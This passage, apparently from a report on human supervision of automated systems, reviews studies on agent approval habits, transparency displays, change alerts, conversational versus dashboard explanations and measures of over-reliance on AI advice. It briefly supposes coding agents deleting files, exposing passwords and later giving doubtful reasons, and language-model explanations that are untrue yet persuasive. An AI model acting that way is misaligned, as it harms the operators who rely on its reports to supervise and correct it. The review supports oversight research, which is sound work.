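When an agent asks for approval, the operator can question the action before it happens. But 64 per cent of the developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced were not significantly less likely to do this than the rest (61 per cent compared with 67 per cent). Reviewing the finished code doesn't replace checking the actions, because the code may contain no trace of a deleted file or an exposed password.

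Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and face more approval requests.

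The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative of developers in general. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users more often let it act without asking first, but they also interrupted it more often, so frequent approval doesn't always mean that someone has stopped supervising.

Only 20 per cent of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. If an agent later gives a doubtful reason for deleting something, the other developers may have little to check that reason against.

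Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve, though careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. For survey7_old, the equivalent would be an approval request that shows the file's size and date and includes a warning that the archive has no copy.

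## Choosing what to display, what to announce and what to answer on request

An approval request that warns of a missing backup tells the developer something she wouldn't have asked about, because she assumed there was a copy. Operators of physical systems also wouldn't know to ask about a sensor that fails without any visible sign. But a screen that showed everything an operator might need would be unreadable, and a system that announced it all would constantly interrupt her. For each piece of information, designers have to choose whether to keep it on display, announce it when something happens, or wait until she asks.

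A workable rule has three parts:

- Display what the operator needs constantly or at once.
- Announce what she needs but wouldn't know to ask for.
- Answer the rest on request.

The choice depends on how each option uses the operator's time and attention. She can glance at a display in a second or two, as often as she likes, but every added item makes the others harder to find. An announcement can reach her while she is looking elsewhere, but it takes her attention even when she doesn't need it, and after enough useless ones she will stop reading them. An answer on request takes up no space or attention until she asks, and it can address her exact question, but it helps only if she knows that something is worth asking about and has time to ask.

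For the climbing underwater vehicle, a designer might apply the rule like this:

| Information | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, heading and current step of the plan | Display | She checks them many times in every dive |
| Predicted place and time of surfacing | Display | She needs them at once if a ship appears |
| The two depth sensors disagree | Announce | The track still looks normal, so she has no reason to ask |
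| A ship will pass close to the surfacing point | Announce | She may be watching another vehicle |
| How far the position error would grow at 20 metres | Answer | It depends on a depth that she chooses |
| How often the vehicle has surfaced early before | Answer | It can wait until after the dive |

The way a system presents a fact can change during a dive. It might give the battery charge on request at 80 per cent, announce it at 30 per cent and display it from then on.

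An announcement can also open a conversation. If the dialogue record stores the announcement as the system's first turn, an operator who reads that the depth sensors disagree can type "Since when?" without repeating the subject.

### A sixty-second decision

The time available limits how much information a designer can leave for the operator to ask for. In an invented case, the operator has 60 seconds to decide whether to hold the vehicle below a ship. Each question takes her 20 seconds: 8 to type it, 3 to wait for the answer and 9 to read it. If she needs another 20 seconds to choose and send the order, she can ask only two questions.

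Prepared buttons help less than moving information to the display. If a click takes 2 seconds instead of 8, each exchange takes 14 seconds, and the operator still has time for only two in the remaining 40 seconds. If the screen already shows why the vehicle is climbing and where it will surface, she can use both questions on things it doesn't show, such as whether the depth reading is right and what would happen if she held the vehicle at 20 metres.

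These figures assume that the answer is already at the surface. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Keep Me in the Loop* that underwater acoustic links carry much less data than radio and often can't carry everything an operator needs for an informed decision. If a message takes 20 seconds each way, a question about information held only on the vehicle takes 57 seconds: 8 for typing, 40 for waiting and 9 for reading. The vehicle should send such information before anyone asks for it, and the display should show how old it is.

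In *Shared Mental Models as A Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie argue more generally that a complex, fast-changing environment limits how much a machine can achieve by making itself transparent, because people and machines both have limited capacity to think and communicate.

### The three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014 as a guide to what operators should know about a machine they supervise. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the model's three levels. The vehicle examples are invented.

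| Level | What the operator should learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and proposed actions | "Climbing to the surface for a GPS fix" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including constraints, risks and trade-offs | "Position error is 16 metres and the limit is 15" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely that is and how uncertain the prediction is | "Surfacing in 4 minutes, 250 to 350 metres from the ship" |

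The levels apply Endsley's three levels, perceiving, comprehending and projecting, to the machine. Chen and colleagues don't consider all three necessary in every case. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, not the reasoning. In the 60-second case, the display could show the position error and its limit only when the operator presses a "Why?" button.

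The model covers what an explanation should contain but not how it should reach the operator. Researchers have mostly tested it by adding levels to a transparency display.

### Experiments with transparency displays

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked participants to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, so participants couldn't safely accept every recommendation.

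At the lowest level of transparency, operators saw only the basic plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The highest level added the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

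According to Bhaskara, giving reasons raised the rate at which participants accepted correct recommendations by 11 per cent, to 87 per cent. Adding information about uncertainty raised it only to 89 per cent. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100 per cent on this measure and still get three missions in eight wrong, so researchers also have to count how often people reject bad advice.

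In the other early experiments that Bhaskara reviews, reasons generally helped performance, but the effects of showing uncertainty were mixed. Mercado's participants trusted the agent more when they saw uncertainty information. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, reasons raised trust, but adding uncertainty information didn't raise it further. That experiment was the only one of the five to measure situation awareness, which improved when the display showed reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. In a study by Stowers and colleagues, uncertainty information made the interface seem less usable.

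The experiments generally found no increase in the workload participants reported, though too much information may still overwhelm operators, as Bhaskara suggests. The wording may be part of the problem. One message in the Stowers study warned that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent assumed it would be quick. An operator can't do much with that unless she knows how long the search might take and whether a longer one would change the choice of plan. A message such as "The search could take 10 to 40 minutes, and above 30 the other plan is better" would help her decide.

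A later, larger review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), covers 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical work. The overall trend favoured transparency. The review describes a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, for people who responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. This conclusion doesn't extend to people who only monitored the machine. Results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how far designers had built the information into the main display.

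#### Reasons take time to read

The same group then tested working professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 nautical navigators the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The study used four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

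More transparency improved situation awareness without raising workload, but the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Displaying an explanation saves the operator from typing and waiting, but she still has to read it. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with such displays in time-critical work.

Complex traffic made everything except comprehension harder at every level of transparency. For comprehension, transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity. This suggests the reasons helped where the navigators would otherwise have struggled most. Their task was to interpret what the system was doing, so the result is stronger evidence about understanding than about when they would have intervened.

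#### Nuclear control rooms

The most realistic of these tests used full-scope simulators, which reproduce a nuclear plant's control room. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews. The first two made the plant's local automation visible, including its controllers, interlocks and protection systems. Crews performed better, as the researchers had expected.

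In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits didn't appear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to automation that acts as an agent. The vehicle's planner and the language-model agents in the previous section are closer to the automation in the third experiment than to that in the first two.

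A machine that carries out a procedure may be harder to make transparent than an interlock, because its state includes where it is in a sequence and what it will do next. Another possible cause is the separate displays, which crews had to look at as well as the plant. The review of 17 experiments gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because where the information was placed mattered there too. For the underwater vehicle, drawing the predicted path on the map the operator already watches is safer than opening a window about the planner. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) takes a visual approach to helping people understand path-planning software.

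### When more reasoning makes people check less

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on complacency, which is when people stop checking a machine that can be wrong. In a simulation, participants supervised a convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route, which participants accepted or rejected. They also had to watch for threats and handle messages from command.

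Each participant saw one of three kinds of message. The shortest only recommended changing the path. A longer one added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also gave the time of the report behind the reason, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, the map showed possible events on the current route but nothing about the alternative route. Giving the reason made participants less complacent. Adding the time of the report made them more complacent again, lowered their performance and made their trust match the agent's reliability less closely.

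The time of a report is true and potentially relevant, but Wright and colleagues describe it as ambiguous. If a report of fog is an hour old, the fog may have cleared or thickened since, and participants couldn't tell which from the message. A participant with other work to do could easily give up on the question and accept the advice. The vehicle's display could cause the same problem by showing "GPS error estimate, 14 minutes old" without indicating whether the estimate is still usable. An operator who could ask "Does the age matter?" might resolve this in one turn, but neither experiment let participants ask.

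The second experiment added information to the map about the alternative route. Giving the agent's reason now made little difference to complacency. Giving the time of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, and participants decided faster but performed worse. Performance also depended more on individual differences, such as spatial ability.

Wright's (2016) dissertation on these experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that participants with the fuller map rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations, whatever messages they saw. More rejections aren't necessarily better, because some of the rejected advice may have been right, but the fuller map gave participants something to compare the advice with. Designers should therefore display the surroundings as well as the machine's reasons. If the ship is on the map, the operator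 can see for herself that a proposed surfacing point is too close to it.

### Announcing what changed

A display works only while someone is looking at it. Operators leave to answer a call or deal with another vehicle, and when they come back they have to work out what has happened. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) studied this on a simulated ship that uses computer-controlled thrusters to hold its position. Two experienced operators of such ships had told the researchers that they detect developing failures by watching for changes in key values. But people often miss even large changes on a screen and overestimate how well they notice them.

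Twenty-two students, trained for the task because experienced operators were scarce, monitored nine values such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. At the end of each scenario an alarm sounded, and they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. In half of the scenarios, they spent about the last two minutes on an unrelated task and returned to monitoring when the alarm sounded. Arrows marked any value that had risen or fallen significantly in half of the scenarios. Each arrow stayed on the screen, so it was still there when the student looked back.

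| Mean | No interruption, no arrows | No interruption, arrows | Interruption, no arrows | Interruption, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| Reported workload (0–150) | 49.6 | 52.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 64.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 64.8% |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy almost to the level of people who had never looked away, and they lowered workload. The accuracy gain of 20 percentage points was statistically significant, but each student gave only three responses in each condition, so it amounts to 0.6 of a response per person.

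Without an interruption, the arrows didn't help. Accuracy was 10 points lower with them, but that difference could easily be chance. There is only weak evidence for the abstract's claim that the arrows raised workload in this condition, since the difference is about 3 points on a 150-point scale and the results section doesn't test it separately. The experiment does support the conclusion that the benefit of the arrows depended on whether the person had been away.

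Interrupted students were still slow with the arrows. They took 23.9 seconds to reach a correct response, compared with 26.4 without the arrows and 14.6 for students who had neither arrows nor an interruption. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain the remaining delay with an earlier account of recovery after interruptions. A returning operator has to find out what has changed and remember what she was doing, and the arrows helped only with the first. A better message for the vehicle's operator would cover both: "While you were away, the position error rose from 6 to 14 metres. You were checking whether the vehicle could finish line 3."

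These findings support showing changes when the operator returns rather than marking them all the time. The system could detect her return from her first click after several minutes of inactivity, or she could press a button marked "What did I miss?"

#### When to interrupt

The system has to announce some information because the operator may not look back in time to use it. How late the announcement can come depends on the decision she has to make. In the earlier incident with the cargo ship, the operator has three minutes from the start of the climb to order the vehicle to hold at 20 metres. If she needs one minute to decide, the system has to announce the ship within the first two. If it waits for a more certain prediction of the ship's course, the warning may be better but come too late for her to act on.

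Early warnings are more often wrong, and false or trivial ones use up attention. If each announcement takes 6 seconds to read and one in 20 contains something the operator needs, she spends two minutes reading for each useful announcement. That is worth it if the useful announcement saves a vehicle, but not if it only saves her a glance at the battery gauge.

The system can make announcements less disruptive by timing them well. News that won't affect a decision for ten minutes can wait until the operator has finished typing a command, and the system can drop a message that has stopped being true in the meantime. Lyons's 2013 framework, which Bhaskara also describes, goes further and has the machine sense whether its operator is tired or distressed, but the system doesn't need that ability to detect that she is halfway through a command.

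MIRIAM, the chat system for underwater vehicles, warns users about faults and a critical battery without being asked. It ranks events by importance and pins critical alerts in place. Users can also set reminders, such as one to ask maintenance to check a battery. These let operators choose in advance what the system should announce, which is useful when they know they will need something but can't deal with it yet.

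### Asking as well as looking

The experiments with displays and arrows gave people information they hadn't requested. There is much less evidence on whether operators do better when they can ask for it. In the driving study by Molaei and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot understood the scenes no better than people who only watched the videos. The evaluation of MIRIAM is closer to real supervision, and its result is more encouraging but harder to interpret.

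Robb and colleagues recruited 16 employees of the company that makes the existing map and status table for these vehicles. All of them had helped develop that interface, but the chat was new to them. They watched a recorded simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the chat window beside the map. They used the early version of MIRIAM, which didn't yet give reasons.

The experimenter paused the mission at set points and asked eight questions in all, such as how much of the mission was complete and whether the battery would last to the recovery point. The share of correct answers measured situation awareness. After each answer, participants said whether it had come from the chat, the map interface or both.

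They named the chat as a source for a median of six of the eight answers and the map interface for four, counting "both" towards each. If everyone named a source for every answer, the averages imply that about four answers came from the chat alone, two from the map interface alone and two from both. Robb and colleagues hadn't expected people to prefer the chat to an interface they had helped to build. Several comments help explain the preference. Eight participants liked how easily or quickly they could get information from the chat, and one said it gave access to facts that only an expert could find in the map interface.

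Participants who used the chat for more of their answers got more answers right. The correlation was 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for spatial style, which is how strongly a person prefers to think in diagrams and layouts. People with a stronger spatial style used the chat less and scored lower. With only 16 people, the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.9. Everyone got between five and eight answers right, so the correlation is based on differences of at most three questions. The paper also reports a correlation of -0.58 between scores and use of the map interface, but this is largely the same finding, because answers that didn't come from the chat usually came from the map interface.

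No group worked without the chat, so the study can't show that the chat caused better awareness. People who were already following the mission closely may have known better what to ask. The awareness questions may also have suited the chat, since it could return figures such as mission progress. Participants also seem to have been able to consult the interface before answering, so a correct answer may show that someone could find a fact quickly, not that they were already aware of it.

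The result also doesn't separate answers from announcements, because MIRIAM posted its alerts and progress updates in the same window as its replies. A participant who learned of a low battery from an alert would have named the chat as the source. Five participants praised these notifications, and one wrote that they helped with situation awareness throughout the mission, especially when combined with the map interface. Two participants thought there was sometimes too much information, perhaps partly because the mission was sped up and updates that would normally come every eight minutes came every minute.

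#### Questions the chat couldn't answer

MIRIAM handled 86.4 per cent of queries appropriately, excluding misspellings and questions outside its scope. Including misspellings lowers the figure to 84.0 per cent, and including questions outside its scope lowers it to 78.8. The lowest figure is the relevant one for an operator, because she doesn't know the system's scope when she types. If each question has a 78.8 per cent chance of success, three in a row have a 49 per cent chance of all succeeding, compared with 64 per cent at the 86.4 per cent rate. Language models now interpret wording better than MIRIAM's hand-written rules did, but they don't give a system data it never stored.

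One participant complained that it was hard to rephrase a question once he or she had it in mind. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was and got no explanation, although the system itself had reported the fault. The developers later added definitions of terms. Designers can foresee questions about what a system announces, so for every announcement it should be able to answer "What does that mean?" and "What should I check?"

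One participant used the chat differently, to confirm what the map seemed to show, and thought this would make operators more confident in their decisions. This check is useful if the chat and the map get their data from separate sources. If both use the same faulty depth sensor, the operator will only become more confident in a wrong reading. The chat's answer should therefore name the sensor its data came from.

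Another participant wanted the chat and the map to work together, so that coordinates in an answer would also appear on the map. Robb and colleagues planned to add this and to let users click a vehicle to show which one they are asking about. Linking the chat and the map might particularly help people with a strong spatial style.

### Speech and text

An operator can hear an announcement while she is looking at something else, and she can ask a question aloud while her hands are busy. Speech doesn't save much time, though. At ordinary rates, an answer of 30 words takes about 9 seconds to read and 12 to hear. If she needs 3 seconds to speak a question, a fully spoken exchange takes 18 seconds instead of 20, while speaking the question and reading the answer takes 15.

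Text stays on the screen, so an operator can reread a number, compare it with an earlier one or click it to ask more. A spoken answer is gone once it ends, and in a control room it has to be heard over radios, alarms and colleagues. But text can go unnoticed, so a participant in the MIRIAM study suggested adding sound to critical alarms. Later versions of the system had both speech input and output.

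Speech may also affect how people treat advice. In *Can we talk?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2020) studied a talking software teammate with unmanned aircraft in mind. Twenty-four participants did a computer task adapted from one that Endsley and Kaber had used to compare levels of automation. Voice communication significantly improved their performance and their sense of working as a team. The experiment also measured situation awareness, but the abstract does not report an improvement in it.

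At the higher levels of automation, where the teammate gave advice on decisions, Bogg and colleagues' participants consistently followed the voice's recommendations, even when that meant behaving in new ways and taking more risks. The participants performed better on average, so much of the advice was presumably worth following. The same habit would be dangerous with a system that sometimes gave bad advice, particularly if the operator's awareness of the situation hadn't improved along with her performance.

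A designer can use speech to get the operator's attention and put the information and controls she needs for the decision on the screen. When the ship approaches, the system could announce only "Ship near surfacing point". The screen would show the distance, the time left to act and the ship's position on the map. It would also have a button for holding the vehicle at 20 metres and another for asking what would happen if she did.

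## Preventing fluent answers from winning undue agreement

An operator who can question a machine may come to follow it as readily as Bogg and colleagues' participants followed a voice, because each clear answer is also an argument for the machine's view. For example, she might suspect that a climbing vehicle has a faulty depth sensor, while the system recommends leaving the vehicle alone. After three fluent answers to her questions, she drops her objection. This prevents a needless intervention if the vehicle was coming up for a GPS fix, but if the sensor had failed, she has given up the right decision. Researchers need measures that distinguish these cases, because her agreement looks the same in both.

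### Measuring both kinds of mistake

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures. For both, a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, then decides again.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person ends up right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person stays right.

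Both run from 0 to 1. They leave out cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on.

In an invented example, an operator reviews 20 alarms and decides whether each is real or false. The machine is right about 14 of them.

| | Machine right (14 alarms) | Machine wrong (6 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first judgement is right | 9 | 4 |
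| Her first judgement is wrong | 5 | 2 |
| She is right after seeing the advice | 13 | 1 |

She corrects 4 of her 5 mistakes in the first column, so her RAIR is 0.80. She keeps only 1 of her 4 right answers in the second column, so her RSR is 0.25. Her total rises from 13 to 14, and anyone measuring only accuracy would conclude that the advice had helped. But she gave up three of her four sound objections, and the machine alone would have scored 14.

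Her agreement with the machine changed far more than her accuracy did, rising from 11 of the 20 alarms at first to 18 at the end. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures of agreement, neither of which depends on whether the machine was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the machine's, here 18 of 20. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer, here 7 of 9.

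The change in her score is what she gains from good advice minus what she loses to bad advice:

RAIR × 5 − (1 − RSR) × 4 = 4 − 3 = 1

This treats every mistake as equally harmful. If losing a sound objection does *c* times as much harm as correcting a mistake prevents, the advice is worth having only when 4 is greater than 3*c*, or *c* is below about 1.33. Losing an operator's objection may lead to the loss of a vehicle, while a correction may only prevent a wasted dive.

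Neither measure means much alone, because someone who always follows the machine has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A person who accepts the machine's advice at random in a fixed share of disagreements would get two values that add up to about 1, so a higher sum suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The operator, whose sum is 1.05, hardly distinguishes between the two, since she accepts right advice 80 per cent of the time and wrong advice 75 per cent of the time.

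Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and machine together do better than either does alone. The operator doesn't meet this standard because her 14 only equals the machine's.

A table in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three schemes for counting over-reliance. The traditional one includes cases where the person had independently made the same mistake as the machine. By that count, the operator over-relied on 5 of 6 wrong recommendations instead of 3 of 4. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the traditional scheme, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' and two used a third. Seven studies found that attempts to improve reliance worked, five found harm and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices.

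A combined score can also hide what happens when the machine is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant. The improvement therefore came from people accepting correct advice more often.

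### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chat

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used RAIR and RSR to compare a chat with a dashboard. They recruited 306 people online, most of them without a background in machine learning. Each person judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a model's advice, and earned a small bonus for each right decision. The model was right about seven of the ten. Participants were in one of five groups:

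- **Advice only:** no explanations.
- **Dashboard:** five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, including feature attribution, a counterfactual and a what-if tool.
- **Preset chat:** the same explanations, which people requested by choosing from fixed questions.
- **Evaluative chat:** the preset chat, with prompts to examine the three features that had mattered most in the person's first decision.
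- **Language-model chat:** a GPT-4 agent that took typed questions, ran the same explanation methods and put the results into words.

| Mean | Advice only | Dashboard | Preset chat | Evaluative chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final agreement with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
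| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

RSR was significantly lower in every group that had explanations than in the group with advice only, and significantly lower with the language model than with the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). The evidence for a rise in RAIR is weaker, because only the preset chat differed from advice alone and the overall test (p = 0.026) did not meet the 0.0125 threshold that He and colleagues had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

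Accuracy hardly changed because people using the language model accepted more bad advice as well as more good advice. Each loan had only two possible answers, so average accuracy and agreement together determine how many right and wrong recommendations people rejected. With advice only, people ended up rejecting about 1.7 of the seven right recommendations and 0.9 of the three wrong ones. With the language model, they rejected about 0.9 and 0.2. They gained 0.8 of a correct answer by accepting more good advice and lost 0.7 by accepting more bad advice, a net gain of 0.1 per person. They also spent 40 minutes longer on the study.

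Every group also did worse than the model alone, so participants would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a machine's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow either the person or the machine, whichever is more accurate on average. A low RSR would then not hurt the score. But that would be a reason to have no operator at all. Operators are there because they can catch some errors, perhaps with information the machine lacks, and explanations that persuade them to drop their objections to those errors defeat that purpose.

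The exact RSR values are less certain than the general pattern. Only three loans came with wrong advice, so each person's RSR rests on at most three cases, and someone who made all three of the machine's mistakes independently has no RSR. He and colleagues chose two of the three errors from the model's high-confidence predictions, which may be unusually hard to resist. The language-model group's two measures add up to only 0.59. This could mean that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the sum can also fall below 1 if researchers score people with no relevant cases as zero. The differences between groups are therefore easier to interpret than the sum. Comparisons with the language-model group are also less certain because He and colleagues added it after preregistering the experiment and recruited it separately.

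The results give little support for the abstract's claim that the chat can produce a better understanding of the model than the dashboard. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two chats with preset questions. On an objective measure, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. No measure of trust differed significantly between the dashboard and the chats, although the abstract also claims higher trust for the chat.

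People in the language-model group sent 1,946 messages, or about three per loan. Roughly 40 per cent were based on suggested questions. Some people asked the chat for its opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. An operator who does this may feel she has consulted a second adviser, but if the chat only rewords the first model's output, she has no new evidence.

The participants were members of the public judging files that did not change while they typed. Operators know their systems better and may hold on to sound objections more firmly, or they may be too busy to defend them. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 57 people in three groups. Its means, standard deviations and test statistics for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR match those of He and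 colleagues to two decimal places.

Explanations don't always lower RSR. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, using advice that was wrong half the time. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced its advice, RAIR rose from 30 to 39 per cent. RSR fell from 72 to 69 per cent, but that drop could easily be chance. A few highlighted words may have left people freer to disagree than a conversation would, but the two experiments also differed in task and in how often the machine was right.

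### Why explanations may win agreement

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from a 2002 paper by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. People often overestimate how well they understand the way something works, and discover the gaps when they try to explain it. An operator who has read a clear account of the vehicle's planner may feel she has checked the planner's decision when she has only followed the account.

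The loan experiment fits this idea but doesn't test it. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding kept fewer of their sound objections (reported understanding had a correlation of −0.29 with RSR). But people with a trusting disposition also reported more understanding and had lower RSR, so trust could account for some of the link.

The objective measure is also inconclusive. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decisions, and He and colleagues scored how closely these matched the model's most important features. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. Higher scores also went with lower RSR, by almost the same amount (−0.30). A more direct test would be to have people explain the model's decision in their own words, then check whether their confidence fell and whether they returned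 to their first judgement.

Operators may also agree too readily because a prose answer replaces the evidence. An operator who reads "The vehicle is climbing for a GPS fix because its position error has passed the limit" gets a finished conclusion, whereas she would have to draw her own from two depth readings that disagree. The conclusion is quicker to read, but it leaves out any evidence that didn't fit. Some answers may also be untrue, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and an operator who sees only the prose can't check them against the evidence.

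The conversation may also persuade operators. Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, expected dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, were less hopeful. They proposed that a chat seems more human than a static display, which affects whether people think it is trying to help or persuade them, and therefore how far they rely on it. If this is right, giving a system a name and a friendly manner could change an operator's decisions without adding any information.

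### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer. In one form, the person has to make a judgement before the system shows its own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations alone did, but people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. Most of the benefit went to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. An operator who dislikes such thinking, or is too tired for it, may type any answer to make the advice appear.

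Making a first judgement before seeing the advice does not by itself prevent undue agreement. Everyone in the loan experiment made one, because RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without it. Yet people who then read the language model's long, fluent explanations showed very low self-reliance, giving up most of their sound objections. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show whether deciding first helped at all.

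A system for operators could use the first judgement to decide what its explanation must address. Before showing its recommendation, it could ask the operator whether she would let the vehicle surface or hold it at 20 metres, and why. If she answers, "Hold it, because I don't trust the depth reading," the system must address that objection. A reply about the GPS fix would not do so. The system should keep the objection open on the screen until she has seen both depth readings, so that if she changes her mind, she does so because of the readings.

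Asking operators questions after the advice may also help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answers can help them spot flawed claims. For the vehicle, the system could ask, "What would you expect to see if the depth sensor had failed?" This question is harder to answer without thinking than "Are you sure?", and the operator can check their prediction on the display.

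Either kind of question takes time. An operator with three minutes to decide can spare 15 seconds for a first judgement, but if she has only 60 seconds, that is a quarter of her time, and the advice may come too late to correct a mistake. The system could ask for a first judgement only when there is enough time and a wrong decision would be hard to undo, and show its advice anyway if she doesn't respond.

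### Putting the evidence in view

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when they can open the evidence with one click. In the study, 208 crowd workers evaluated a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also read a justification of the verdict, and another read an account of what made the model certain or uncertain. The rest read text that only restated the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

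Participants found the evidence the most useful information in every condition, whether the model was right or wrong. But they used it less when they had a written explanation, and turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may not look flawed, so it gives people no such reason to check the evidence. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. The people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may therefore be the least likely to check it.

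Visible evidence can have a strong effect. In an early version of the experiment, people had unlimited time to judge whether each claim was true. In the first three trial sessions, they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the model. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the model's output. An operator reviewing a mission afterwards may similarly do better with the sensor logs than with a conversation about them.

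Links to evidence are a weaker remedy. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people over-relied less on a language model when its answers listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The researchers had checked that the sources were good, so seeing the names alone may have helped. *Is That Clear?* reports a finding from the same line of work that explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that checking tools can't solve the problem alone, because the user still has to decide which answers to check.

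An operator's screen can remove that decision by showing the evidence beside the answer. If the system attributes the climb to a GPS fix, the screen could plot the readings from both depth sensors and the position error next to the explanation, with the 15-metre limit marked. The operator can then see that the sensors disagree without having to suspect it first. The fuller map in Wright's experiments served the same purpose.

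More detail about the advice does not replace evidence about the situation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested advice broken down by type of input. People overrode wrong advice less often when they saw this breakdown, even though separate recommendations can reveal that the inputs disagree.

### Giving evidence for and against

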